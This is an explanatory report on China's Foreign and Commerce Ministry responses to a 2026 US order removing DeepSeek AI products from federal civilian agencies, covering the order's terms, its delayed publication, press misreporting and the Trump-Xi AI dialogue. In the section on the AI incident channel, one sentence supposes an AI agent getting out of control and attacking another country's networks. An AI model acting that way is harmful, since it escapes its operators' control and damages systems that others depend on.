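# China's official response to the US federal ban on DeepSeek, October 2026

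## The American order against DeepSeek

The United States has barred the products of DeepSeek, a Chinese artificial intelligence (AI) company, from its federal civilian agencies, which are the executive departments and agencies outside the military and intelligence services. The US Department of Homeland Security (DHS) disclosed the order, dated 24 July, on 19 October 2026. The same day, the US government sanctioned five other Chinese entities over AI trade secrets stolen from Google. China's Foreign Ministry and Commerce Ministry objected on 20 October, and a vice commerce minister made related remarks on 22 October. The ministries accused Washington of stretching the concept of national security too far and of departing from what Donald Trump and Xi Jinping had agreed. They also defended Chinese AI as safe and rejected the charge of theft.

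### DeepSeek and the ways people use its models

DeepSeek, founded in July 2023, belongs to High-Flyer, a hedge fund in Hangzhou, China. It makes large language models, which are AI systems that write text or computer code in response to typed prompts. The company became famous in January 2025 for its R1 model. It claimed that R1 could match more expensive leading models while needing less than $6 million worth of computing power from older, weaker chips, according to Inside Global Tech's *U.S. Federal and State Governments Moving Quickly to Restrict Use of DeepSeek* (2025). Some observers doubted the claim, but by late January DeepSeek's app was the most downloaded in the United States.

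The models reach users by three routes, which differ in where the user's words end up.

The simplest way to use DeepSeek's models is through the company's own app or online service. A user opens an account and types a prompt, and DeepSeek's computers generate the answer and send it back over the internet. DeepSeek therefore receives the prompt, along with any information about the user available from the account and device.

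DeepSeek also releases open-weight models, which anyone can download and run on their own machines. The weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and they determine its answers. An office could run such a model on a server with no outside connection, so its prompts would never leave the building. Chan (2026) reports in *DeepSeek fires back at U.S. federal agency ban* that these models are widely available in the United States and mostly free.

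Finally, other companies build DeepSeek's models into their own products, such as customer service tools or coding assistants. The vendor may pass its customers' prompts on to DeepSeek's service or run a downloaded copy of the model on its own servers. Customers see the vendor's brand and may not know whose model the product uses. This makes it harder for a government to remove DeepSeek from its systems, and Udinmwen (2026), in *DHS orders federal agencies to eliminate DeepSeek from their systems*, calls tracking such products a major challenge.

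### Restrictions before the order

American officials began to restrict DeepSeek within days of its rise. On 24 January 2025 the US Navy told its members not to use the models for work or privately. The agency that runs the Pentagon's networks began blocking access on 28 January. Around 30 January the administrative office of the House of Representatives forbade staff to install DeepSeek on official phones and computers, and on 31 January NASA barred DeepSeek from its devices, networks and data.

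Texas was the first state to act, banning Chinese-affiliated AI apps on state government devices on 31 January. New York followed on 10 February and Virginia on 11 February. Virginia's governor cited studies that had found security flaws and the risk that the Chinese government might obtain user data, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Governor of Virginia adopted executive order banning use of Deepseek*. Virginia's ban also prohibits contractors from using DeepSeek on equipment that the state owns or leases, and prohibits anyone from using it over the state's wireless networks.

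Each of these rules applied only to the body that made it or to the government under that body. In Congress, Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Darin LaHood introduced a bill on 7 February 2025 to keep DeepSeek off government devices. Congress passed a narrower law in December 2025. Section 6604 of the annual defence act for fiscal 2026 directs the Director of National Intelligence, who oversees the US intelligence agencies, to write standards for removing DeepSeek from those agencies' national security systems, including systems that contractors run for them. The text, reproduced in the legislation database AGORA as *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 6604*, requires exceptions for research and for national security purposes. It defines its target as "the DeepSeek application or any successor application or service" and does not mention other companies' products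 that run on DeepSeek's models.

Before the DHS order, civilian agencies decided for themselves whether to block models like DeepSeek. *DHS to ban DeepSeek from federal civilian agencies* (Johnson, 2026) reports that some did, as the Department of Commerce confirmed in 2025. The order replaced that discretion with a single rule for all civilian agencies.

### How an exclusion order comes about

DHS acted under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 (FASCSA), which governs what the federal government buys and from whom. In 2017 DHS directed executive agencies to stop using the products of Kaspersky, a Russian cybersecurity company, and Congress then passed FASCSA to create a standing procedure for such cases, according to Mondaq's *DNI Issues First FASCSA Exclusion and Removal Order Against Acronis AG*.

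The procedure starts with a referral, in which someone inside or outside the government tells the Federal Acquisition Security Council, an interagency body, that a product, service or supplier may endanger national security. The council examines public and non-public information. It can then recommend exclusion, which would bar agencies from buying the product, or removal, which would require them to take it out of their existing systems and replace it, or both.

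The council cannot impose either measure itself. It sends its recommendation to the Secretary of Homeland Security for civilian agencies, the Secretary of Defense for defence systems, or the Director of National Intelligence for intelligence systems. That official decides whether to issue an order. A company targeted by an order has limited recourse under the council's rules, according to Inside Government Contracts' *First Order Issued Under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act* (2025).

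The government has rarely used this power. The first order came in 2025, seven years after the law was enacted, when the Director of National Intelligence excluded products made by Acronis, a Swiss cybersecurity firm, from intelligence contracts and systems. Congress wrote the procedure well before DeepSeek existed, and it is not limited to Chinese suppliers.

### What the order requires

The DeepSeek order is titled Exclusion and Removal Order #2026-01 and carries the name of Markwayne Mullin, the Secretary of Homeland Security. DHS published it as an appendix to a notice in the Federal Register, the US government's official journal. Bot Mutiny's *DHS Orders Federal Civilian Agencies to Remove DeepSeek AI From Their Systems* (2026) quotes it at length.

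Mullin imposed both measures that the law allows, exclusion and removal. Under the exclusion, agencies had to stop buying from DeepSeek and its affiliates as soon as it was issued. The ban also covers the lists of approved products from which agencies choose, their service providers' equipment lists, and online marketplaces. Under the removal, agencies must immediately take products from DeepSeek and its affiliates off their systems, unless they seek an exception.

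Agencies must remove DeepSeek's own products, which include the app, the online service and, on a plain reading, the downloadable models. They must also remove "third-party products and services developed using DeepSeek implementations". This wording would cover a vendor's chatbot that runs on a downloaded DeepSeek model, even if the chatbot sent no data to China. On this point the order goes well beyond the defence act, which names only DeepSeek's own application and its successors.

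The order does not cover national security systems or systems that hold compartmented intelligence information, which only specially cleared people can access, even when a civilian agency runs them. The exemption does not permit the use of DeepSeek on those systems. It fits the division of authority in FASCSA, which lets the defence secretary and the intelligence director issue their own orders.

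An agency that wants to keep a DeepSeek product must apply in writing to the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the part of DHS that protects civilian government networks. It must give a "compelling justification", for instance that removal would stop it from carrying out an essential function or that the national interest requires an exception, and describe any other safeguards it could put in place. CISA answers each request in writing. Agencies had 60 days from the order's issue to apply. Johnson describes this rule as a demand for 60 days' advance notice, but the wording that Bot Mutiny quotes, "within 60 days of the issuance of this order", sets a deadline.

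Until removal is complete, Mullin encouraged but did not require agencies to monitor traffic in and out of their networks, keep fuller logs, tighten controls on outgoing data and flag unusual activity. The secretary is to review the order within a year and annually after that. EconoTimes' *DHS Files DeepSeek Order Notice 87 Days After Its Listed Release Date* (2026) notes that the order contains no estimate of what removal will cost.

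The order applies to the purchases and computer systems of civilian agencies and imposes no general ban, according to The Korea Times' *US orders removal of China's DeepSeek products from federal civilian agencies* (2026), so private firms and individuals in the United States can still use DeepSeek. The order does affect federal contractors, because a standard clause in federal procurement rules forbids them to supply a product covered by an applicable FASCSA order or to use one in carrying out the contract, according to PilieroMazza's *FASCSA Enforcement Begins*. A software company with a federal contract may therefore have to keep DeepSeek out of that work, though the clause as PilieroMazza describes it does not cover the company's work for other customers.

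### Three months without publication

The signed order gives 24 July 2026 as its "Original Release Date". DHS filed the notice with the Federal Register on 19 October, 87 days later, and the Register published it on 20 October. The order's restrictions had been in force since it was issued.

The notice does not explain how to count the 60 days agencies had to apply for exceptions. If the period ran from 24 July, it ended on 22 September, 27 days before the public could learn that the order existed. Agencies presumably had the order during the summer, since it required them to act at once, so the late publication did not necessarily prevent any of them from applying. Whether any did is unknown. But a company that had built DeepSeek's technology into a product for the government could not have learned from the Federal Register, while the window was open, that its customer needed an exception.

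The starting date is uncertain. Chan puts the order in late July, and Nagle (2026), in *DHS Discloses July Order Stripping DeepSeek AI from Federal Civilian IT Systems*, also dates it to July, but Johnson reports that Mullin's letter ordering the exclusion dates from 26 June. EconoTimes notes that the public order does not explain the difference. The better supported date is 24 July. If the order began on 26 June, the gap before filing was 115 days and the window for exceptions closed on 25 August. With either date, the window closed before the disclosure.

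The order against Acronis had a similar lag. It took effect on 11 July 2025, and the intelligence director's office published it 69 days later, on 18 September, according to Morgan Lewis' *FASC Issues First FASCSA Exclusion Order* (2025). Two cases hardly establish a practice, but they weaken any suspicion that DHS held back the DeepSeek order for reasons specific to DeepSeek or timed its release to a particular moment in relations with China. The dates show that Mullin made the decision in the summer, so events in October cannot have prompted it.

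### The risks that DHS names

Mullin wrote that DeepSeek's models present "multiple threat vectors", or ways harm could reach a government system. The order sets them out in a summary of risks.

- DeepSeek is a foreign company with its servers in China. DHS describes it as privately owned and does not call it an arm of the state.
- The Chinese state can demand access. According to DHS, China's legal system gives the government's cyber and intelligence services extensive authority to enter the infrastructure of private companies.
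- DeepSeek collects data about its users. Anyone who opens an account on a service that DeepSeek hosts hands over personal information, and DHS adds that the company may also track users and "digitally fingerprint" them, which means recognising a person's device by its particular combination of features.
- Prompts can contain sensitive material. A government employee or a vendor who types such material into DeepSeek's applications may thereby transfer it to China. Mullin warned that this information, alone or together with public data, could give China usable intelligence on Americans and on government programmes.
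- The software itself may be unsafe. DHS wrote that the models "may contain malware or other security vulnerabilities", malware being software that someone has designed to do harm. It also cited research that had found several critical flaws in DeepSeek's iPhone app.

These risks depend on how the technology is used. DeepSeek collects account data and receives prompts when someone uses its own service or another company's product that passes prompts to it. An agency that runs a downloaded model on an isolated machine sends DeepSeek nothing, so of the listed risks, only malware or flaws in the model would still apply. The order nevertheless requires agencies to remove downloaded models as well as the service.

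DHS based its account of the risks on DeepSeek's own privacy policy, a report by a House select committee and an analysis of the iPhone app by the security company NowSecure, among other sources. The public text reports no confirmed breach of a government system through DeepSeek. DHS described most of its concerns as things that may or could happen, which is usual under a law that lets officials act on a risk before any damage occurs.

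DHS's case for removing DeepSeek concerns the security of government data and systems, and does not depend on whether DeepSeek copied anything from American models. In a joint advisory on 8 September 2026, CISA, the National Security Agency and the FBI accused DeepSeek and five other Chinese companies of large-scale distillation, meaning that they trained their AI models on the outputs of leading American ones. The order does not cite the advisory, which came 46 days after the date on the order.

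## What the two Chinese ministries said between 20 and 22 October

The Chinese government responded within a day of the order becoming public. Officials made four relevant statements between 20 and 22 October, but only two were about DeepSeek.

| Time in Beijing | Speaker | Form | Subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 October, by 15:12 | Mao Ning, Foreign Ministry spokesperson | Spoken reply at a regular briefing | The DeepSeek ban |
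| 20 October, by 21:17 | Commerce Ministry spokesperson | Written answer | The DeepSeek ban |
| 20 October, by 21:57 | Commerce Ministry spokesperson | Written answer | The trade-secret sanctions |
| 22 October, by 15:22 | Jiang Chenghua, vice commerce minister | Remarks at a press conference | Trade policy, including rules for AI |

The times are those of the earliest known postings online, so the statements themselves came slightly earlier. Washington was 12 hours behind Beijing.

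### Mao Ning's reply at the briefing

Mao took questions at the Foreign Ministry's regular briefing on the afternoon of Tuesday 20 October. The state broadcaster CCTV had published her reply on DeepSeek by 15:12, in a video report by 王 and 赵 (2026), *视频丨外交部：中方一贯反对将科技经贸问题政治化*. The question came from Agence France-Presse (AFP), according to 孟 (2026), *美政府要求美联邦机构必须停止使用DeepSeek等中国人工智能企业，外交部回应*. AFP's reporter said that Washington was telling federal agencies to stop using DeepSeek and other Chinese AI companies because they might transfer sensitive data, and asked for China's comment.

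Mao answered in a single sentence that China "consistently opposes" (一贯反对) overstretching the concept of national security (泛化国家安全概念) and politicising matters of technology, business and trade (将科技经贸问题政治化). In the English version by the state news agency Xinhua, which appeared in People's Daily's *China slams U.S. ban on DeepSeek AI tools* (2026), she also said the government would "resolutely safeguard" the legitimate rights and interests of Chinese companies.

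Mao treated the ban as another case of something China already objected to, using the word "consistently". She did not address the reporter's point about sensitive data, ask Washington to withdraw the order, threaten a response, or mention Trump and Xi or the five sanctioned entities. The Commerce Ministry made all of the more specific claims that evening.

### How a written answer differs from a briefing

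The Commerce Ministry replied in a format Chinese ministries call 答记者问 ("answering reporters' questions"), publishing a question and its reply together on its website. The ministry names neither the reporter nor the spokesperson, so outsiders cannot tell who asked the question, or whether anyone asked it in those words. China Daily's *China opposes US restrictions on DeepSeek* (2026) describes the text as an "online statement" made in response to "a media query".

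At a briefing, reporters choose their own questions and ask them in front of colleagues, and someone can follow up on an evasive reply. The Foreign Ministry also publishes a transcript that names the outlets. *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Mao Ning's Regular Press Conference on October 20, 2026* (China's Foreign Ministry, 2026) opens with questions from Xinhua, the Russian broadcaster RT and Phoenix TV.

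When a ministry answers in writing, it controls the wording of both the question and the reply. On 20 October, AFP's reporter included the American reason for the ban, the risk to sensitive data, in the question. The question the Commerce Ministry published that day describes the ban on purchases and the order to remove existing products, but gives no American reason for either.

The Ministry of Commerce (MOFCOM) lists written answers and briefing exchanges separately on its English-language website. It filed an earlier written answer, about trade talks in Malaysia, under "Spokesman's Remarks", and it publishes exchanges from its briefings under "Press Conference".

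The Commerce Ministry routinely issues written answers, many of them late in the evening. It issued one about British remarks on China's car industry on 19 October, the night before the DeepSeek answer, and another on 9 September, a day after the American advisory on distillation. The September answer (商务部, 2026) opens with the same stock sentence as both October answers, 我们注意到有关情况 ("we have noted the situation"). It runs to six paragraphs, in which the ministry argues in detail that distillation is normal practice in the industry. The ministry can therefore use a written answer for a point-by-point rebuttal when it wants to make one.

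### Why two ministries spoke

Both ministries probably commented because they have different responsibilities and schedules, though neither said why. The Foreign Ministry's spokespeople take questions on almost any subject at frequent briefings, so AFP could ask about the ban there within hours of the disclosure. The Commerce Ministry is responsible for trade, export controls and trade countermeasures, so a ban on buying a Chinese company's products falls within its remit.

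The Commerce Ministry briefs the press less often. The broadcasts listed in the financial news outlet Yicai's *一线发布丨商务部召开例行新闻发布会* (2026) include the ministry's regular briefings on 14 May, 21 May and 24 September 2026, all Thursdays at 3 p.m. The news about DeepSeek broke in Beijing on a Tuesday, and a written answer allowed the ministry to respond the same day.

Both ministries objected to overstretching national security and to politicising technology and trade, in almost identical Chinese. This is weak evidence that they coordinated, because these are stock phrases. The Commerce Ministry had already accused Washington in September of "politicising and instrumentalising" (政治化、工具化) a technical matter, and it used the same two words in October.

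### The Commerce Ministry's answer on DeepSeek

The Chinese news site ifeng had published the Commerce Ministry's answer (商务部, 2026) by 21:17 (9:17 a.m. in Washington), about six hours after Mao's reply. Xinhua republished the full text (商务部, 2026) from the ministry's website. The answer goes through six steps in four paragraphs.

- The ministry begins with its objection. China is "strongly dissatisfied" and "resolutely opposed" (强烈不满、坚决反对).
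- It then defends Chinese AI. The government gives equal weight to development and security, the ministry writes, and ensures that AI is "safe, controllable and reliable" (安全、可控、可靠). As protection for networks and private data it cites two Chinese laws, the Cybersecurity Law and the Personal Information Protection Law. It adds that Chinese AI companies obey the law wherever they operate and that users around the world welcome their services.
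- The accusation follows. Washington has disregarded the "important consensus" (重要共识) between the two heads of state and imposed discriminatory restrictions on the ground of "so-called national security" (所谓国家安全). The ministry calls this a typical case of overstretching national security and of abusing administrative power to hold down Chinese companies. In its sharpest phrase, the United States is practising suppression and containment under the name of national security (借国家安全之名行打压遏制之实). The ministry alleges damage to Chinese companies' rights, to fair competition and to ordinary business between the two countries in AI.
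- Next come the demands. The ministry "urges" (敦促) Washington to respect facts and market rules, correct its "wrong practices" (错误做法), stop suppressing Chinese companies and revoke the restrictions.
- The ministry also offers to talk. It "hopes" (希望) that Washington will carry out the consensus and make good use of the AI dialogue mechanism (中美人工智能对话机制), the channel between the two governments for talks on AI. The stated purpose is to build trust and manage differences.
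- It ends with a warning. China will follow events closely and take "all necessary measures" (一切必要措施) against any conduct that does "substantive harm" (实质性损害) to its interests.

The ministry switches from "urges" to "hopes" when it moves from demands to proposals. Its demands, offer and warning are all in the final paragraph, so it objected to the ban without making talks conditional on the ban's withdrawal.

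In its reply, the ministry writes about "Chinese AI companies" in general and never mentions DeepSeek, although the question includes the company's Chinese name, 深度求索, and the order singles it out. The ministry defends the whole industry and Chinese regulation, but does not address any of the specific risks that DHS listed, including the Chinese state's legal access to private companies' systems.

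The ministry also does not mention the order's July date. Its question correctly dates the American announcement to 19 October, but the reply does not indicate whether Beijing knew of the order before then.

### The separate answer on trade secrets

Forty minutes after posting the answer on DeepSeek, ifeng posted another Commerce Ministry answer (商务部, 2026), about the US sanctions on the five entities. The US had imposed them under the Protecting American Intellectual Property Act of 2022 (PAIPA), which provides for sanctions over significant theft of trade secrets. The two-paragraph reply is less than half as long as the one on DeepSeek. A copy on the financial site Wallstreetcn credits it to the ministry's news office (商务部新闻办公室, 2026).

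The ministry accuses the United States of hyping up (炒作) a "so-called" problem of trade secret theft and of stigmatising (污名化) Chinese companies. It calls the sanctions egregious in nature (性质恶劣), a phrase it does not use about the DeepSeek ban. It writes that Chinese AI companies have grown quickly through long work in basic research (长期深耕基础研究), steady investment, their own innovation and open cooperation, and that this growth has "nothing to do with" (无关) the alleged theft. The ministry is again writing about the industry, and does not name the five entities or discuss what each of them did.

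It then asks Washington to take a "correct" view of Chinese companies' progress, stop smearing them and protect the wider trade relationship. It warns that China will respond with "necessary measures" (必要措施) if the United States does not correct its mistake soon. Unlike the other warning, this one leaves out "all" and sets no threshold of substantive harm, but makes a response depend on whether Washington backs down.

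The ministry treated the two American measures as separate disputes and made a different argument about each. In its answer on the sanctions, it did not appeal to the consensus between Trump and Xi, mention the AI dialogue mechanism, or accuse Washington of overstretching the concept of national security. That accusation would have made little sense as a reply to an accusation of theft.

### Jiang Chenghua's remarks on 22 October

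Two days later, Vice Minister of Commerce Jiang Chenghua (蒋成华) touched on security and AI, but in general terms. Jiang was speaking at a central government press conference, held by the State Council Information Office, on commerce under the 15th Five-Year Plan, China's economic plan for 2026 to 2030. *培育消费新动能 拓展开放新空间*, a Xinhua report (谢 and 黄, 2026), describes the plans for consumer spending, foreign trade and investment that Jiang and four of the ministry's department heads presented.

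Jiang said the digital divide, the development deficit and the overextension of security (安全泛化) had become worldwide problems, according to *商务部：将与世界各国一道 共建AI国际经贸规则* (2026), an item on the Chinese financial website 东方财富网. Jiang then promised that China would uphold the trading system centred on the World Trade Organization, promote an open AI "ecosystem" and work with other countries on international economic and trade rules for AI (人工智能国际经贸规则).

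The newspaper Legal Daily (法治日报) also reported the plan for AI trade rules, in *商务部明确“十五五”时期商务高质量发展重点任务* (2026). It added that the ministry intends to improve its own export controls and security reviews. The ministry also wants stronger laws against foreign sanctions, interference and "long-arm jurisdiction", a Chinese term for a state enforcing its laws beyond its borders.

Both ministries had used the word 泛化 against the DeepSeek ban, so an informed listener might well have thought of the ban when Jiang said 安全泛化. But Jiang does not mention DeepSeek or the United States in these reports, and the timing suggests a prepared remark. The press conference started at 3 p.m. and the financial website had published its item by 3:22, so Jiang probably made the remark in the opening presentation. According to 潘 (2026), in *事关外贸、“China Haul”、消费 这场发布会定调*, one of that presentation's four themes was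 China's contribution to global economic governance. The remark is useful evidence that the ministry applies its complaint about security to the world economy at large, but it was not a further reply to DHS.

The Commerce Ministry does not appear to have held a regular briefing on Thursday, 22 October, where reporters could have asked more about DeepSeek. Jiang's press conference, which 四川在线's *国新办举行新闻发布会 介绍推进“十五五”时期商务高质量发展有关情况* (2026) had announced the day before, filled the usual time slot. The ministry scheduled its second regular briefing of October for the 29th, according to 每日经济新闻's *预告：10月29日下午3时 商务部召开10月第2次例行新闻发布会* (2026). The known statements on the ban from these three days therefore all date from 20 October.

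### What news reports mixed up

Most English-speaking readers met these statements through news stories, and several of those stories changed who had said what, or about what.

Fortune's headline said that DeepSeek "fires back" at the ban and wrongly attributed Mao's phrase about overstretching national security to the company. In the article itself, Chan and the Associated Press correctly attribute the phrase to Mao and report that DeepSeek had not immediately responded to a request for comment. The story went online at 9:16 a.m. Eastern time, a minute before the earliest known posting of the Commerce Ministry's answer, and contains nothing from that ministry.

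Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. sanctions on Chinese AI companies* (2026), published shortly before midnight in Beijing, caused more lasting confusion by joining the ministry's two answers with the word "Meanwhile". It opens with the DeepSeek ban, moves on to the trade-secret sanctions and the sentence about basic research, then returns to demands that the ministry had made only in its answer on DeepSeek. A reader could easily conclude that the ministry was defending DeepSeek against a charge of theft. DHS had made no such charge in its order, and the ministry had written the passage about research in response to the sanctions on five other entities.

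The same story never mentions DeepSeek. It describes the American measure as an order to stop using AI products "from Chinese companies", which makes the ban sound much broader than it is. Chinese reports of Mao's briefing had already made it sound somewhat broader. Xinhua's report, 邵 and 董 (2026), *外交部：中方一贯反对将科技经贸问题政治化*, refers to "DeepSeek等" AI tools, and 等 usually means "and others".

Xinhua also changed the warning. Its English version states that China will take "all necessary measures" but does not mention substantive harm, and the promise now seems to cover the sanctions as well as the ban. The agency's Russian and Arabic services repeated the combined account the next morning in *Китай выражает сильное недовольство в связи с санкциями США против китайских компаний* (2026) and *وزارة التجارة الصينية* (2026).

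Xinhua made a smaller mistake about the date. Its English report of Mao's briefing, which People's Daily republished, gave Monday, 19 October as the day the US government "ordered" its agencies to stop using DeepSeek, but that was only the day of the disclosure.

Two other state-run outlets reported the answer on DeepSeek more carefully. China Daily kept it separate from the sanctions and preserved the condition of substantive harm, but left out the reference to Trump and Xi. The fullest English version is Global Times' *China slams US' ban of DeepSeek from government systems* (2026), which includes nearly every sentence but moves the accusation ahead of the defence of Chinese AI. It also translates the ministry's repeated term 重要共识 as "important common understandings" in one place and "important consensus" in another.

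## The consensus between Trump and Xi

The Commerce Ministry accused Washington of disregarding the consensus between the two heads of state and asked it to carry out that consensus. Its answer on DeepSeek does not give the date of the consensus or any of its terms. The ministry could mean the results of Xi's state visit to the United States, which had ended less than four weeks earlier, or everything the two leaders had agreed on since Trump returned to office.

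### Three meetings in eleven months

In a briefing that Xinhua published in Chinese on 26 September 2026, China's foreign minister, Wang Yi, said that Trump and Xi had met three times and spoken by phone five times in Trump's second term. They met in South Korea at the end of October 2025, in Beijing in May 2026 and in Washington in September 2026.

Trump and Xi called a truce in their trade war in South Korea. According to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Strikes Deal on Economic and Trade Relations* (2025), China agreed to stop the flow of chemicals used to make fentanyl, to "effectively eliminate" its current and proposed export controls on rare earths (metals used in magnets and electronics) and other critical minerals, and to end its retaliation against American chipmakers and other large US companies. In return, the United States suspended for a year a rule that extended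 its export restrictions to companies at least half owned by blacklisted firms. Chinese documents refer to the outcomes of the trade talks in Kuala Lumpur, where negotiators had prepared the deal.

At their May meeting, Trump and Xi agreed on a general formula, to build a "constructive relationship of strategic stability" on the basis of fairness and reciprocity, according to the White House fact sheet *President Donald J. Trump Secures Historic Deals with China* (2026). The fact sheet also states that Trump "reached consensus" with Xi on several issues, so both governments use the word. Wang explained the formula to mean that cooperation comes first, competition has limits, differences stay under control and both sides can expect peace.

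In May, the governments also planned two joint bodies. A Board of Trade would handle trade in non-sensitive goods, and a Board of Investment would be the official channel for investment talks, according to the South Korean outlet fnnews (2026).

Xi then made a state visit to Washington from 23 to 25 September, his first to the United States in 11 years. Hunnicutt and Brunnstrom (2026), in *Trump, Xi wrap up summit with tea and tour of US archives*, describe a summit of personal diplomacy without big economic breakthroughs. Associated Press' *China and the U.S. agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) reports no major breakthroughs, but cites analysts who thought the smaller steps were worthwhile because they gave officials regular ways to stop problems from escalating.

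### The two accounts of the September visit

The White House released a fact sheet on the results, *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), late on 25 September. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs published its own list, *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026), the next day.

According to the Chinese list, the leaders added "respect" to the May formula, making it "respect, fairness, and reciprocity". They agreed to support each other in hosting two international summits later in the year, and took a common position on Iran and on tolls in international waterways. They endorsed their trade negotiators' work, set up talks on AI, and noted joint successes against drug crime. They also recalled that their countries had been allies in the Second World War, and arranged for two giant pandas to go to Atlanta.

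On several points the two governments described the results differently.

| Subject | China's list | White House fact sheet |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the AI talks | China-U.S. AI Dialogue | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue |
| Next round of AI talks | In November 2026 | By November 2026 |
| Tariffs | An arrangement to cut tariffs on $30 billion of goods, which the leaders ordered their officials to carry out | Consensus on recommendations for better tariff treatment of $30 billion of non-sensitive goods in each direction |
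| Coal | Not mentioned | China will import at least 10 million tonnes in 2027 and again in 2028 |
| Rare earths | Not mentioned | The two sides will keep working on American concerns about supply |

ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both clauses on AI, which match almost word for word apart from the name and the date. The tariff entries differ more, as China presents a finished arrangement while the White House refers to recommendations. ChinaTechNews' *US China trade deal* (2026) lists the goods, including seafood, wood, cosmetics and medical devices from the United States, and toys, small appliances and holiday decorations from China.

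The governments also disagreed about what to call AI. Trump prefers "super intelligence", and *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the White House announced both sides had agreed to use the term. The Chinese list uses "AI". When a reporter asked about this on 26 September, a Foreign Ministry spokesperson said that China respected the American wording, according to the state broadcaster CCTV, but the spokesperson did not adopt it. In October, the Commerce Ministry was still writing 人工智能, the ordinary Chinese term for artificial intelligence.

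CCTV published the list under the title 中美达成八点成果共识. Its last word, 共识, is the one the Commerce Ministry used on 20 October. The Foreign Ministry translated it as "understandings", while Xinhua's *China, U.S. reach consensus on eight outcomes in Xi's visit* (2026) has "consensus". Since the list includes both a tariff arrangement and a shared memory of the Second World War, 共识 evidently covers anything the leaders agreed on, whether or not it obliges either government to act. To show that Washington broke a commitment, the Commerce Ministry would need to point to an item that contains one.

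### How the AI dialogue works

The ministry pointed to one item, the AI dialogue mechanism, which grew out of the trade negotiations. Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) reports that the two countries' economic and trade teams discussed AI during their consultations in New York just before the summit. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Chinese Vice-Premier He Lifeng met there on 20 September. The link to trade may explain why a trade ministry recommended the mechanism in a dispute about cybersecurity.

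Bessent's side proposed that each government notify the other of AI incidents that threaten national security. *U.S. and China propose AI risk notification mechanism ahead of Trump-Xi talks* (Sedensky, 2026) quotes Bessent as wanting more transparency "between the No. 1 and the No. 2 AI powers in the world". The officials also discussed how to share information about AI risks and give early warning of threats, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *US, China agree to open AI incident reporting channel*.

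A few days later, Trump and Xi approved the dialogue, in which officials exchange views on the risks and benefits of AI, and a separate communication channel for AI incidents. Some commentators have likened the channel to the "red telephone" of the Cold War. If an AI agent in one country got out of control and began to attack networks in the other, for example, the first country's government could use the channel to explain that the attack was an accident. Neither government has defined what counts as an incident, and Berkowitz notes that it is also unclear what the two sides would have to tell each other.

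Experts interviewed for *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026) thought the two countries could cooperate on shared weaknesses such as cybersecurity and agree on crisis procedures. The main obstacles were mistrust, commercial rivalry and American accusations that Chinese companies had stolen AI technology. *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) noted that the summit had ended without a formal AI agreement, but it was written hours before the White House published its fact sheet. The clauses published afterwards set up talks and a channel but contain no rules for AI products or the companies that make them.

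The governments also had different ambitions for the talks. On 28 September, Anadolu Agency's *China says dialogue with US 'important pathway' for advancing AI* (2026) reported that Beijing warmly endorsed the dialogue. Stan's *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (2026) reported that Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, also supported dialogue but wrote that it must not "drift toward global governance".

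In September, Wang told reporters that the leaders had agreed to "make good use of" (用好) the mechanism to discuss risks and benefits and to prevent the misuse of AI. In October, the Commerce Ministry repeated the phrase but gave the purpose as building trust and managing differences. That purpose is broader than the one in the two published clauses, and it would let officials raise a dispute like the one over DeepSeek.

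### Whether the consensus protects Chinese AI companies

The ministry did not explain how the ban disregards the consensus. The charge is correct only if Trump and Xi reached a consensus, it covers how Washington treats Chinese AI companies, and the DHS order goes against it.

Trump and Xi almost certainly reached some kind of consensus. Both governments published results, the main items overlap, and the White House itself has used the word "consensus". It is harder to show that those results cover Chinese AI companies.

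None of the eight items on China's list deals with the DeepSeek ban. The item on AI provides for talks and an incident channel, and the item on trade covers tariffs, the negotiating bodies and an extension of the 2025 truce. Neither the list nor the published summaries of the White House fact sheet contain any commitment on government purchasing or on access to the American market for Chinese software. The Board of Investment's job includes resolving obstacles to investment, according to 信報財經新聞's *習特會丨白宮稱中國明年起兩年分別進口至少1000萬噸美國煤炭*, a report from a Hong Kong financial newspaper. This comes closest to covering the ban, but a federal agency that stops using DeepSeek's app is not blocking an investment.

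The September results contain no promise about AI companies, although the two governments had shown in 2025 that they could make similar commitments. China then promised to end its retaliation against American chipmakers, and the United States suspended a rule that affected Chinese companies. The White House also limited the September tariff arrangement to non-sensitive goods such as toys and seafood. The negotiators were making progress by leaving out products that raise security questions.

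The ministry could rely instead on the general formula of respect, fairness and reciprocity. Wang gave each word a meaning.

- Respect covers each country's sovereignty and territory, its political system and path of development, and its core interests and major concerns.
- Fairness means cooperating for mutual benefit and settling differences through consultation. Neither country should treat relations as a contest that only one can win, or seek an absolute advantage for itself.
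- Reciprocity means that the two countries are equals. Neither should bully the other, and each should address the other's concerns.

By these definitions, the ministry's complaint is reasonable. Washington singled out a Chinese company and, as far as the public record shows, did not consult Beijing first. But the published American texts do not adopt Wang's definitions. An American official could accept the same three words and still defend the ban. Reciprocity, for instance, might mean that each government may keep the other country's AI off its own computers. The three words are general enough to criticise or defend almost any trade measure, so they cannot show on their own that Washington broke its word.

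In the talks on 24 September, Xi told Trump that the two countries should draw on their respective strengths in AI "rather than guarding against each other", according to Xinhua's *Xi calls for translating new vision of China-U.S. relationship into action* (2026). Banning DeepSeek as a threat to government systems is a way of guarding against China. But Xinhua does not report that Trump accepted Xi's proposal. In its report, Trump says only that the countries should keep talking and cooperate more on AI. China's list of results does not include the remark about guarding either.

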